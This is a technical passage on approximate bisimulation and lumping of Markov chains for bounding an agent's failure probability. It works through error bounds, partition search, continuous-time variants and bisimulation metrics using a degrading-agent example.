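Under the looser definition, the probabilities that related states fail at the next step are within ε of each other. Related states also satisfy the same "ε-robust" formulas of the logic PCTL, which are formulas whose probability thresholds can shift by ε without changing which states satisfy the formula. The second guarantee does not help in the example, because a formula that compares the probability of failing within two steps with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is not 0.01-robust. Some intermediate state always has a probability too close to the threshold.

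### From similar states to blocks

Even ε-bisimilarity does not directly determine which states to merge, because tolerances add up along a chain of states. If s and t are ε₁-bisimilar and t and u are ε₂-bisimilar, then s and u are (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar. In the example, t₀ is 0.01-bisimilar to t₁, t₁ to t₂, and so on up to t₁₀₀. Over these hundred links the tolerance grows to 1, which is no constraint because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. An analyst who merges every pair of 0.01-bisimilar states therefore puts t₀, from which the agent never fails, in the same block as t₁₀₀, from which it always fails.

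The solution is to require that R itself comes from a partition, so that every two states in a block satisfy the condition directly. Spork and colleagues prove that the looser definition and ε-bisimulation then coincide. Both then amount to Bian and Abate's condition that any two states in a block have distributions over blocks within ε of each other in total variation distance.

Bian and Abate build the merged model by picking one representative state from each block and using its transition probabilities for the whole block. They prove that each state is ε-bisimilar to the merged state that replaces it. This also holds if the merged model averages the states in each block, whatever the weights, because a distribution within ε of several others is also within ε of their average. An analyst can therefore state an error bound even if the weights are wrong.

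Choosing the weights well can halve the tolerance. With equal weights, the degrading agent's merged model fails with probability 0.05 per step. This is 0.05 away from the failure probabilities of both c and r, which are 0.1 apart.

### How the error grows with the number of steps

Bian and Abate prove that if s and t are ε-bisimilar, their probabilities of failing within k steps differ by at most

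$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\le k\varepsilon.$$

One of the linked copies starts in s and the other in t. Whenever the two are in ε-bisimilar states, they move into ε-bisimilar states again with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore remain in ε-bisimilar states for all k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. While they do, their labels agree, so either both have failed or neither has. The probability that exactly one of them has failed by step k is thus at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, so their probabilities of failing by step k differ by at most that amount.

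Bian and Abate's own proof is by induction on the number of steps. It splits the possible moves from s and t into pieces of equal probability and pairs pieces that lead to ε-bisimilar states. Finding this pairing is the difficult part, because a single transition may have to be split into several pieces, so they use an extension of Hall's theorem, which gives conditions for matching the members of one set with those of another.

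For c and r, with ε = 0.1, the bound at five steps is 0.41. The true failure probabilities are 0.081 and 0.410, so the true difference is 0.33. This difference peaks at about 0.39 after nine or ten steps. By fifty steps it has fallen to 0.029, because the agent has probably failed by then from either start, while the bound has risen to 0.995.

The bound applies to any property that depends only on the labels seen during the first k steps, not just to failure. One such property is "the agent reaches its goal within 100 steps without first entering a hazard". Bian and Abate also express the bound as a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between s and t, and an observer watches the labels for k steps, then guesses the starting state. If the two distributions over label sequences are d apart in total variation, the observer's best strategy is right with probability ½ + ½d. For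 c and r over five steps, this probability is about 0.66.

No smaller bound holds in general. The previous section compared an agent that never fails with one that fails with a tiny probability at each step. If that probability is ε, the two agents are ε-bisimilar. After k steps, their failure probabilities are 0 and 1 − (1 − ε)^k, so the difference equals the bound for every k.

However, the bound can be far too high for a particular pair of states. The two states in the previous section with different successors are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below 0.5, even though their failure probabilities are equal.

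The table gives the bound for several tolerances and horizons.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

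As a rule of thumb, ε must be smaller than the acceptable error divided by the number of steps. For an agent that takes 5,000 steps, keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires an ε of about two in a million. If the safety threshold is 0.001, the error must be smaller, which requires an ε of around two in ten million or less.

Short horizons are easier to handle. Bian and Abate test the method on a model of the weather at a resort, whose state records whether it is raining and the humidity, on a scale from 0 to 1. They divide the humidity range into 1,000 slices and estimate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The merged model gives 0.365437, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.365845, so the true error is about a seventh of the bound.

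This kind of slicing needs many more cells over longer horizons. For a smooth model with d continuous coordinates, Bian and Abate's sufficient condition requires cells whose diameter is proportional to ε, so the number of cells grows like 1/ε^d. An agent that runs a hundred times longer needs an ε a hundred times smaller for the same overall error. That means 10,000 times as many cells with two coordinates, and 100 million times as many with four.

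### Over unlimited time

For any ε above zero, the bound approaches 1 as k grows, so it does not constrain the probability of ever failing. This limitation comes from ε-bisimilarity itself, not from the proof. Spork and colleagues give three states that are ε-bisimilar to one another, however small ε is, but reach a target with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

Two such states are the pair used to show that the bound is tight. In state a, the agent works safely forever. In state b, it fails with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays in b. From a third state, u, it moves to a or b with probability ½ each. All three states are labelled "working", and from each one the agent remains within the three after one step with probability at least 1 − ε. The states are therefore ε-bisimilar, but the probability of ever failing is 0 from a, 1 from b and ½ from u.

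Whether a and b should count as close depends on the purpose of the comparison. *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais, 2025) considers a communication channel that loses each message with probability ε. It counts ε-bisimulation's placement of this channel near a perfect one as an advantage, since an imperfect implementation should be close to its specification. That is reasonable for a channel used a few times, but for an agent that runs without a time limit, it hides the difference between no risk and certain failure. Some bisimulation metrics put the same two channels at the maximum distance of 1.

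The repair is to give a separate label to every state from which failure is impossible. An agent's run then has two possible outcomes, failure and permanent safety. Let N be the number of steps until one of them occurs. If s and t are ε-bisimilar with the extra label in place, the probabilities of ever failing satisfy

$$|x(s)-x(t)|\le\varepsilon\cdot E_s(N),$$

where E_s(N) is the expected value of N when the agent starts in s. Spork and colleagues prove this bound for Markov chains. It goes back to Haesaert and Soudjani's work on control, *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018).

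The extra label separates a from b in the example, because only a is permanently safe. It also separates u from b for any ε below ½, because the agent moves to a with probability ½ from u but never from b.

The linked copies explain the formula too. At every step before the outcome, the copies separate with probability at most ε. If they stay together until the copy from s reaches an outcome, the other copy has the same label and so has the same outcome. The probability of a step i before or at the outcome is P(N ≥ i), so the total probability of separating is at most

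$$\varepsilon\sum_{i\ge1}P(N\ge i)=\varepsilon\cdot E_s(N).$$

Stopping the sum at i = k gives a finite-horizon version, in which ε multiplies the expected number of steps the agent takes before reaching an outcome or the horizon. Suppose an agent's runs last 20 steps on average and ε is 0.0001. The probability of ever failing is then off by at most 0.002, even if a few runs last for thousands of steps. The bound 1 − (1 − ε)^k gives 0.095 at a horizon of 1,000 steps because it is calculated as if every run lasted all 1,000 steps.

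This bound is also tight. Suppose an agent's run ends with probability p at each step, in either failure or permanent safety. From s, each outcome has probability p/2 per step. From t, failure has probability p/2 − ε per step and permanent safety has probability p/2 + ε. A run lasts 1/p steps on average from either state. The probability of ever failing is ½ from s and ½ − ε/p from t, so the difference is ε/p, which is exactly ε times the expected number of steps. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the difference is 0.1.

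The formula is useful only if runs end in far fewer than 1/ε steps on average. It is not useful for c and r, because the agent takes ten steps on average to fail from r and the formula gives 0.1 × 10 = 1. The true difference in the probability of ever failing is zero, since the agent is certain to fail from both states. The formula holds with either of the two states as the starting point, and one of them can be the merged state, so an analyst can take the expected number of steps from the merged model.

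*Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of completing a task. Haesaert and Soudjani run the usual recursion on the small model but subtract the one-step error at every step, instead of correcting at the end, and replace any negative result with zero. Nothing more is subtracted once the task is complete, so the total loss is at most the one-step error times the average time to completion. That average is infinite if some runs never complete the task, so the count of steps also stops when the agent enters a set of states it can never leave.

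Spork and colleagues improve the bound further by counting changes of block instead of steps. Their "branching" ε-bisimulation ignores how long the agent stays in its current block and compares only the probabilities of where it goes when it leaves. The error in the probability of ever failing is then at most ε times the expected number of block changes before an outcome. From both c and r the agent eventually leaves W for F with probability 1, so they satisfy this condition with ε = 0, and the bound is correctly zero. But the relation does not account for timing, and it gives no better guarantee than 1 − (1 − ε)^k for failure within a fixed number of steps.

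### Finding a good approximate partition

Computing which states are ε-bisimilar involves repeatedly calculating the largest possible flow through a network, and takes time of order n⁷ for n states. This is polynomial, but for Gross and Spieker's obstacle-avoidance chain, which has 15,625 states, n⁷ is about 2 × 10²⁹. The comparable figure for exact lumping was 12 million.

Finding a partition is harder in principle. Spork and colleagues prove that the following problems are NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP:

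- deciding whether two chains are related by an ε-bisimulation that is also a partition;
- deciding whether two chains become exactly bisimilar after changes of at most ε, in L1 distance, to each state's transition probabilities;
- deciding whether two states are branching ε-bisimilar.

There may be no single coarsest partition for refinement to find. Suppose three states fail with probabilities 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 per step and the tolerance is 0.01. An analyst can merge the middle state with either of the others, but not with both. In a larger model, each such choice affects which other states the analyst can merge.

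Two models can also be ε-bisimilar without being slightly distorted copies of the same model. For every ε up to ¼, Spork and colleagues construct two ε-bisimilar chains that remain non-bisimilar after any change of up to ¼ in L1 distance to each state's transition probabilities.

Checking a proposed partition takes only polynomial time, and so does building the merged model from it. An expert can therefore suggest the blocks, and a program with access to the transition probabilities can compute the smallest ε for which they are valid.

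Even when the transition probabilities are unknown, an analyst may still know which transitions are possible. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study states that remain bisimilar under any reassignment of probabilities to the existing transitions. They find that states which remain bisimilar under all sufficiently small reassignments do so under all reassignments, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding such states. But two different states meet this requirement only if every possible successor of one is equivalent to every possible successor of the other. A state from which the agent may or may not fail at the next step can therefore never share a block with another state. Even in the modified agent from the previous section, which fails with probability 0.02 per step from both c and r, these two states would need separate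 blocks.

Fatmi and colleagues also consider the opposite question, whether some reassignment of the probabilities would make two states bisimilar. Deciding this is NP-complete. Like ε-bisimilarity, the resulting relation is not transitive, so it does not divide the states into blocks. A state can be made bisimilar to each of two others even when no reassignment makes those two bisimilar to each other.

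### Agents that act in continuous time

In a continuous-time Markov chain, an agent waits in each state s for an exponentially distributed time before it moves. The exit rate E(s) is one divided by the average wait in s. Two states can therefore differ in where the agent goes, how soon it goes there, or both.

Quasi-lumpability for continuous-time Markov chains compares transition rates, which are the exit rate multiplied by the transition probability. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can be misleading. In one of its examples, raising a rate from 10 to 11 hardly affects the chance of reaching the goal by a given time, but requires a tolerance of 1. The same tolerance also allows a change elsewhere in the chain that cuts the probability of moving to the goal from 1/2 to 1/21.

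Their (ε, δ)-bisimulation treats the two differences separately. Related states must have the same labels, transition probabilities that match up to ε as before, and exit rates that satisfy |ln E(s) − ln E(s′)| ≤ δ, so that neither rate exceeds the other by more than a factor of e^δ. The use of a ratio makes the tolerance comparable for fast and slow states. If q is the largest exit rate in the model, the probabilities of failing by time t differ by at most

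$$1-e^{-qt(e^{\delta}(1+\varepsilon)-1)}.$$

The formula comes from the discrete bound. One can replace the continuous chain with a discrete one that steps when a clock ticks, at random times with average rate q. If the agent's current exit rate is below q, it sometimes stays put at a tick. In this chain, related states are τ-bisimilar with τ = e^δ(1 + ε) − 1. The number of ticks k by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, and averaging the discrete bound 1 − (1 − τ)^k over k gives the formula.

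When δ is zero, the bound is tight, so keeping the error to at most θ requires ε to be at most −ln(1 − θ)/(qt). An agent that makes up to 60 moves per hour on average has qt = 1,440 over a day, so an error of at most 0.01 requires ε to be at most about seven in a million.

When only the rates differ, the bound can be much too high, since a faster agent reaches the same outcomes sooner. For example, the degrading agent might take ten hours on average to degrade and another ten to fail, while a copy does both 5% faster. A formula from Spork and colleagues for chains of equal stages shows that the two agents' probabilities of having failed by any given time differ by at most 0.026. The difference peaks after about 19.5 hours, when the general bound is 0.10. After 1,000 hours the general bound exceeds 0.99, but both agents have almost certainly failed, so the true difference is nearly zero.

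## Error bounds for a given merged chain

The tolerance ε measures how much the states of a block differ, whatever weights the analyst gives them. For a fixed choice of weights A and merged matrix Π, Michel and Siegle bound how far the resulting model drifts from the true chain in k steps. They work out the error that one step adds and sum over the steps.

### How the error accumulates

Write μ_k for the true distribution over all states after k steps, as a row vector. The merged model has a distribution over blocks, π_k = π₀Π^k, and the weights spread it over the individual states as π_k A. The error is the difference e_k = π_k A − μ_k. Adding and subtracting π_{k−1}AP gives

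$$e_k=e_{k-1}P+\pi_{k-1}(\Pi A-AP).$$

The term e_{k−1}P is the old error carried one step forward by the true chain, and the other term is the new error added at this step. The error matrix ΠA − AP measures how inexact the model's steps are, and it is zero when the earlier condition ΠA = AP holds.

Multiplying by P can't increase the L1 size of an error. Surpluses and shortfalls move between states, and may cancel when they meet, but no new ones arise. At worst, then, the old error survives in full and the new error comes on top:

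$$\|e_k\|_1\le\|\pi_0A-\mu_0\|_1+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\sum_B\pi_j(B)\,\tau(B).$$

Here τ(B) is the sum of the absolute values in row B of ΠA − AP. A block with a large error adds little if the agent is rarely in it. Replacing every τ(B) by the largest, written ‖ΠA − AP‖∞, gives a simpler bound that holds when Π is stochastic (its entries are non-negative and its rows sum to 1) and π₀ is a probability distribution:

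$$\|e_k\|_1\le\|\pi_0A-\mu_0\|_1+k\,\|\Pi A-AP\|_\infty.$$

The initial error, ‖π₀A − μ₀‖₁, comes from spreading the starting probability wrongly inside its block. The rest is the dynamic error. As before, the error in the failure probability is at most half the L1 error between the two distributions:

$$|q-p|\le\tfrac12\|\pi_0A-\mu_0\|_1+\tfrac k2\,\|\Pi A-AP\|_\infty.$$

An L1 distance between distributions never exceeds 2, so the bound is empty once it reaches 2, or 1 for the failure probability.

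Michel and Siegle prove that the L1 bound is tight for one step. For any fixed weights and merged matrix with a non-zero error, there is a starting distribution whose error after one step equals the bound. This distribution puts all the probability on the block with the largest τ(B) and spreads it according to the weights. The theorem does not extend to later steps, where errors from different steps can cancel.

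### The bound for the degrading agent

Give the sound state c a weight of 0.834 and the degraded state r a weight of 0.166. These are the shares of its working time that the agent spends in each condition over its first five steps. The merged model then fails with probability 0.0166 per step. For block W, with the states in the order c, r, F, the rows are

$$\Pi A:(0.820,\,0.163,\,0.0166),\quad AP:(0.751,\,0.233,\,0.0166),\quad \Pi A-AP:(0.070,\,-0.070,\,0).$$

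The per-step error is 0.139. The agent really starts in c, so the initial error is |0.834 − 1| + 0.166 = 0.332.

| Steps | Bound on L1 error | Bound on failure error | Merged model | True failure probability | True failure error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 1.028 | 0.514 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.723 | 0.862 | 0.154 | 0.264 | 0.110 |
| 12 | 2.001 | 1.001 | 0.182 | 0.341 | 0.159 |

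By step 12 the bound is empty. At step 5 it is more than 400 times the true error in the failure probability.

The zero in the last column of the error matrix explains part of this. If the agent were sound with probability 0.834 and degraded with probability 0.166, the model's failure probability for the next step would be exactly right. The error arises inside W because, after that step, the model restores the same split between c and r, while the real agent has become more likely to be degraded.

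This holds for every partition, as long as Π = APΛ. Since AΛ is the identity,

$$(\Pi A-AP)\Lambda=\Pi-AP\Lambda=0,$$

so each row of the error matrix sums to zero within every block. A wrong split inside a block affects the failure probability only later, and only if the states of that block differ in how likely they are to lead to failure. Unrolling the recursion for e_k makes this exact. With x_m as the vector of true failure probabilities within m steps,

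$$q-p=e_0x_k+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\pi_j(\Pi A-AP)\,x_{k-1-j}.$$

For the degrading agent at five steps, the initial error puts 0.166 too much probability on r. The probability of failure within five steps is 0.328 higher from r than from c, so this error overstates the risk by 0.054. The later steps each shift too much probability back to c, and together they understate the risk by 0.056. The two errors nearly cancel, but the bound adds their absolute values.

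A smaller bound therefore need not mean a better model. With weight w on c, the bound on the failure error is (1 − w) + 0.1w²k. For five steps, this is lowest at w = 1, where it equals 0.5. That model never fails, and its actual error is 0.081. The weights in the table give a slightly higher bound, 0.514, but a much smaller error, 0.001. For longer horizons, the lowest bound that any weights can give is 1 − 2.5/k, which is already 0.75 at ten steps.

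The bound can also be positive for a model whose failure probability is exact. Suppose the modified agent, which fails with probability 0.02 per step from both c and r, degrades with probability 0.1 and never recovers, and the weights are equal. The partition is lumpable, so q = p at every horizon, but the per-step L1 error is still 0.1 because the model's split between c and r is wrong.

When ΠA = AP, only the initial error remains, and Michel and Siegle show how to get a one-sided guarantee from such a model. If π₀A is at least as large as μ₀ in every entry, the model's values stay at least as large as the true ones at every step. This requires a π₀ that sums to more than 1. For example, the exactly lumpable agent, which recovers with probability 0.05 and has equal weights, needs π₀ = (2, 0) if it starts in c. This doubles the model's five-step figure from 0.226 to 0.452. The true value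 is 0.078 from c and 0.375 from r, so 0.452 is a safe but loose upper bound for both.

### Bounding the failure probability directly

A safety analyst doesn't need the probability of every individual state. One can instead compare the true failure probabilities x_k with the merged model's y_k, copied back to the states as Λy_k:

$$x_k-\Lambda y_k=P(x_{k-1}-\Lambda y_{k-1})+(P\Lambda-\Lambda\Pi)\,y_{k-1}.$$

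The new error contains PΛ − ΛΠ, which is zero exactly when the partition is ordinarily lumpable. There is no initial error, because the comparison covers every starting state separately. A mistake in the probability of entering one block rather than another contributes to the bound only in proportion to the difference between the two blocks' failure probabilities, which come from the small model.

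For the degrading agent, adding the largest new error at each of five steps gives a bound of 0.403 for either starting state. The true errors are 0.001 from c and 0.329 from r. The ε-bisimulation bound is tighter here, at 0.353, because W and F are the only blocks and confusing them is the worst possible mistake. The direct comparison helps more in models with many blocks of similar risk.

In *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026) develop this kind of bound for continuous time, with computer-checked proofs. They first settle which rates the merged model should use when the states of a block have different exit rates. In their example, the agent leaves state s₁ at rate 2 and s₂ at rate 8, so the average waits are 1/2 and 1/8. Averaging the rates gives 5, or a wait of 0.2. Averaging the waits gives 0.3125, or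 a rate of 3.2. Hu and colleagues average the waits, which is equivalent to weighting each state's rate by how long the agent stays there on an average visit.

The resulting model eventually reaches the target state with probability 0.833. The true probability is 0.875 from s₁ and 0.75 from s₂, so even well-motivated rates leave an error. To bound it, Hu and colleagues split the error in each block into its weighted average and the deviations of individual states from that average. The mismatch between true and merged rates has a weighted average of zero in every block, which they use to tighten the bound. The calculation tracks two quantities per block, and the bound holds for every time horizon and starting state. The calculation uses the small model's reachability probabilities, but its coefficients still come from the full chain.

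### Searching for a good partition

So far the partition has been given. An ideal search would find the partition with the fewest blocks that keeps the total bound below a chosen error, but Michel and Siegle note that finding it exactly would generally take longer than analysing the full chain. They compare two kinds of approximate search.

One kind of algorithm, adapted from Bittracher and Schütte, suits chains in which the state the agent enters within a block hardly depends on where it came from. It uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its dominant patterns, to assign a vector to each state. In an ideal chain of this type, states belong in the same block exactly when their vectors point in the same direction, so the algorithm groups states by the direction of their vectors.

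The other kind of method uses partition refinement to look for partitions that nearly satisfy exact lumpability. It starts with all states in one block, compares the total probability flowing into each state from each current block, and splits a block only if these totals differ between its states by more than a tolerance.

On 100 random chains of the first type, each with 200 states and 20 underlying blocks, the direction-based algorithm reached a low error with about 20 blocks, while the splitting algorithm needed about 120 for a similar error. But the splitting algorithm did better overall on the four application models, which describe gene expression in bacteria, predators and their prey, two clusters of workstations that break down and get repaired, and a mobile network (RSVP) in which three devices request capacity for calls.

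| Model | States | Blocks | L1 error per step | Steps for which the failure bound stays within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 43,957 | 30,476 | 0.0060 | 3 |
| Predators and prey | 10,201 | 9,972 | 0.0057 | 3 |
| Workstations | 15,540 | 2,537 | 0.0022 | 9 |
| Workstations | 15,540 | 5,523 | 0 | no limit |
| RSVP network | 842 | 123 | 0.0019 | 10 |
| RSVP network | 842 | 234 | 0 | no limit |

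The last column follows from the bound and assumes no initial error. Michel and Siegle regard several of these reductions as useful in practice. Cutting a model to 15% of its states makes the calculation about 44 times faster, and cutting it to 70% makes it about twice as fast. But if a safety claim needs an error below 0.01, the inexact reductions can support it for at most ten steps. These steps are ticks of a random clock, and in the RSVP model one unit of time is about 30 steps.

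The tolerance given to the splitting algorithm is a poor guide to the final error. For one RSVP partition with 123 blocks, the general guarantee allowed a continuous-time error of 947, while the computed value was 0.057. The error matrix, computed once the partition is known, is a better guide.

Neither algorithm accounts for the initial error, and both are meant for chains in which every state can reach every other. A model with permanent failure does not meet this condition, so an analyst has to put F in a separate block before the splitting starts.

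Michel and Siegle also consider changing Π while keeping the weights. Choosing its entries as weighted medians, instead of the averages in APΛ, minimises ‖ΠA − AP‖∞. For the degrading agent, this lowers the per-step error from 0.139 to 0.083. But the row for W then sums to only 0.917, so the model is no longer a Markov chain and loses probability at every step. The failure bound also no longer has the factor of one half, so its per-step term rises from about 0.070 to 0.083.

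### Changing the blocks along the way

A partition can also change during the calculation. Michel and Siegle describe a 2021 adaptive method by Abate, Andriushchenko, Češka and Kwiatkowska. It begins with every state in its own block and goes through the transitions from the most to the least probable, merging the blocks they connect unless the result would be too large. Because these blocks usually have large errors, the method splits a block into individual states whenever its probability rises above a threshold, and merges them again when the probability falls back below the threshold.

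This keeps the finer bound low because each block's error is weighted by its probability. It works well if the agent is likely to be in only a small part of the state space at a time. It doesn't help with the degrading agent, because nearly all the probability starts in W and the method would split W immediately. Rare failures are also difficult. The states just before a failure may stay merged because the agent seldom visits them, and the error they contribute can be small in absolute terms but large compared with a threshold of one in a million.

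### The smallest exact model

Sonnentag (2025), in *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, drops the requirement that the small model be a Markov chain. The model's states need not be blocks of original states, and its entries can be negative. The only requirement is that π_k A equals the true distribution μ_k at every step k.

The true distributions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … may all be linear combinations of a few vectors. The Arnoldi iteration, a standard method for approximating eigenvalues, builds such a set one vector at a time. Once a step of the chain produces a combination of the vectors already in the set, the small model built from the set is exact. Sonnentag proves that no exact model of this kind is smaller.

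Two vectors are enough to preserve the whole distribution for the exactly lumpable agent when it is equally likely to start in c or r. The original degrading agent needs three if it starts in c, so no reduction is possible. The modified agent with the 0.02 failure probability also needs three from c when it degrades with probability 0.1 and never recovers. Two blocks still give its failure probability exactly, because preserving the risk is a less strict goal than preserving the whole distribution.

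Sonnentag's experiments compared the Arnoldi method with a search based on exact lumpability. When the search found an exact model, it usually ran much faster than the Arnoldi method and had similar or smaller errors. The Arnoldi method found usable approximations for some chains where the search found none. Its main drawback is running time, especially when calculating how large the small model should be.

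### Measuring how far the probability is misplaced

Total variation distance ignores how far apart states are. If a model puts all its probability on a position one millimetre from a robot's true position, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is 1, the same as if it had put the robot in another building. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how much probability has to move and how far, given some distance between states. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (Michel, 2025) derives error bounds in this distance as a step towards models with continuous states.

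With D(t) as the Wasserstein distance between the model and the true distribution at time t, the bound has the form

$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le E-K\,D(t).$$

E is the rate at which merging creates new error, the counterpart of ‖ΠA − AP‖∞. K is a lower bound on the chain's coarse Ricci curvature, which measures how fast two copies of the chain move towards each other from different starting states. If K is positive, old errors fade and the error bound levels off at E/K. If K is zero, the error bound grows linearly, and if K is negative, it grows exponentially.

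When any two different states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is the total variation distance and the curvature K is never negative. Michel improves on the earlier bound if K is strictly positive, but permanent failure usually rules this out. A copy of the chain in F never moves, so a copy in a working state can meet it only by failing too. K is therefore at most the lowest rate of direct failure from any working state, and it is zero if the agent must degrade before it can fail.

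Other distances can give much looser bounds. Michel applies the method to the RSVP network with 123 blocks, using a distance based on the devices' activities and the network's load. No two states are more than 18 apart under this distance, so a bound above 18 is uninformative. E is only 0.165, but the curvature is about −54, and the bound passes 18 after 0.16 units of time. The ordinary L1 bound for a 123-block RSVP model grows by 0.057 per unit of time, so it takes about 35 units to become uninformative.

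### Why the full matrix is an obstacle

The error matrix compares probabilities of individual states, so computing it requires P. For a neural policy, an analyst must run the network on every state with a positive weight and combine its action probabilities with the environment's transition probabilities. Gross and Spieker's obstacle-avoidance chain is small enough for this. But once the analyst has its 892,165 transitions, 100 steps of the exact recursion take only about 89 million multiplications, so bounding the merged model's error saves little work unless the analyst wants to reuse the small model many times.

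For a large language model, nobody can write down P, and it is hard to replace with samples. Logs that record only blocks are enough to estimate Π, but the error matrix sums to zero within every block whether the partition is good or bad, so one-step counts of moves between blocks contain no information about the error's size. With logs of full states, two samples of a thousand long transcripts from the same distribution would have almost no transcripts in common, so their measured L1 distance would be close to 2 even though the true distance is zero.

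An argument from the model's structure can avoid the enumeration. The exact reductions of the workstation and RSVP models follow from their high-level descriptions, in the RSVP model because the three devices are interchangeable. If a neural policy is in control, it must also treat the devices alike for the reduction to stay exact, and ordinary training does not guarantee this.

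## Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a distance between 0 and 1, which is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar. An ε-bisimulation instead allows the same one-step tolerance for every related pair. The distance depends on both the size of a mismatch and how the agent's behaviour differs afterwards, so two states are closer if the agent soon reaches the same successor from both than if its paths diverge. An analyst can use these distances to choose which states to merge and to bound the resulting error.

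### The Kantorovich distance

To compare two states, one has to compare their next-state distributions. The Kantorovich distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance from the previous section, does this using a given distance d between states. It treats one distribution, μ, as a set of supplies and the other, ν, as a set of demands. A transport plan ω moves an amount ω(u, v) of probability from state u to state v, at a cost of d(u, v) per unit. The distance between μ and ν is the cost of the cheapest plan:

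$$K_d(\mu,\nu)=\min_\omega\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v),\quad\text{where }\sum_v\omega(u,v)=\mu(u),\ \sum_u\omega(u,v)=\nu(v).$$

A transport plan ω is a joint distribution over the moves of two copies of the agent, where ω(u, v) is the probability that the first copy moves to u and the second moves to v.

From the sound state c, the degrading agent stays in c with probability 0.9 and moves to the degraded state r with probability 0.1. From r, it stays in r with probability 0.9 and moves to F with probability 0.1. Suppose c and r are a distance x apart, and both are at distance 1 from F. The optimal transport plan from the first distribution to the second leaves the 0.1 already on r in place, moves 0.8 from c to r, and moves 0.1 from c to F. The sum of the probabilities moved, each multiplied by the distance it moves, is 0.8x + 0.1. The total variation distance between the two distributions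 is 0.9.

One can check that no plan has a lower cost by giving each state u a number f(u) such that f(u) − f(v) never exceeds d(u, v). The averages of f under the two distributions then differ by at most the cost of any plan. With f equal to 0 on c, x on r and 1 on F, the averages are 0.1x and 0.9x + 0.1. Their difference, 0.8x + 0.1, equals the plan's cost, so the plan is optimal. In general, the largest difference that such an f can give equals the lowest cost of any plan.

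### The metric as a fixed point

The Kantorovich distance needs a distance between states, which is the thing to be defined. The definition of the bisimulation metric therefore refers to itself:

$$d(s,t)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ and } t \text{ have different labels}\\ \gamma\,K_d\big(P(s,\cdot),P(t,\cdot)\big)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later differences count for less. One can find d by starting with distance 0 between states with the same label and applying the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution.

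For c and r with γ = 0.9, the rounds give 0.09, 0.155, 0.201 and so on. The limit satisfies x = 0.9(0.8x + 0.1), so x = 0.09/0.28 ≈ 0.32.

*Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) traces these metrics to Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden in 1999 and van Breugel and Worrell in 2001. The 1999 definition uses a logic whose formulas take numerical values instead of being true or false, and the distance between two states is the largest amount by which any formula's value differs between them. Van Breugel and Worrell showed that a fixed-point equation gives the same distance.

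Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Their metric compares rewards instead of labels and takes the worst case over actions. Under a fixed policy, with the weights they suggest, it becomes

$$d(s,t)=(1-\gamma)\,|r(s)-r(t)|+\gamma\,K_d\big(P(s,\cdot),P(t,\cdot)\big),$$

where r(s) is the reward in state s. A safety analyst can set the "reward" to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

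### A bound on discounted failure

Let V(s) be the discounted failure probability from s, which is the sum over k of γ^k times the probability of first failing at step k. It equals 1 for unsafe states and satisfies V(s) = γ Σ P(s, u)V(u) for safe ones. Equivalently, if the agent is switched off with probability 1 − γ before each step, V(s) is the probability that it fails before being switched off. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use the same quantity in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* and note that it approaches the ordinary probability of ever failing as γ approaches 1.

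The metric bounds the difference in this value:

$$|V(s)-V(t)|\le d(s,t).$$

The proof is by induction on the rounds of the two recursions. At the start, V₀ is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones, and d₀ is 1 for states with different labels and 0 for the rest, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after n rounds. For two safe states with the same label and any transport plan ω between their next-state distributions,

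$$V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)=\gamma\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\big(V_n(u)-V_n(v)\big)\le\gamma\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d_n(u,v).$$

The equality holds because the plan preserves both distributions. For the optimal plan, the right side equals d_{n+1}(s, t), and swapping s and t gives the same bound in the other direction. Two unsafe states both have value 1, so their difference is 0. States with different labels are at distance 1, and two values can differ by at most 1. The claim therefore holds after every round, and so in the limit.

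Ferns and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the best achievable reward in a Markov decision process. If the reward is not scaled by 1 − γ, the right side becomes d(s, t)/(1 − γ), as in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

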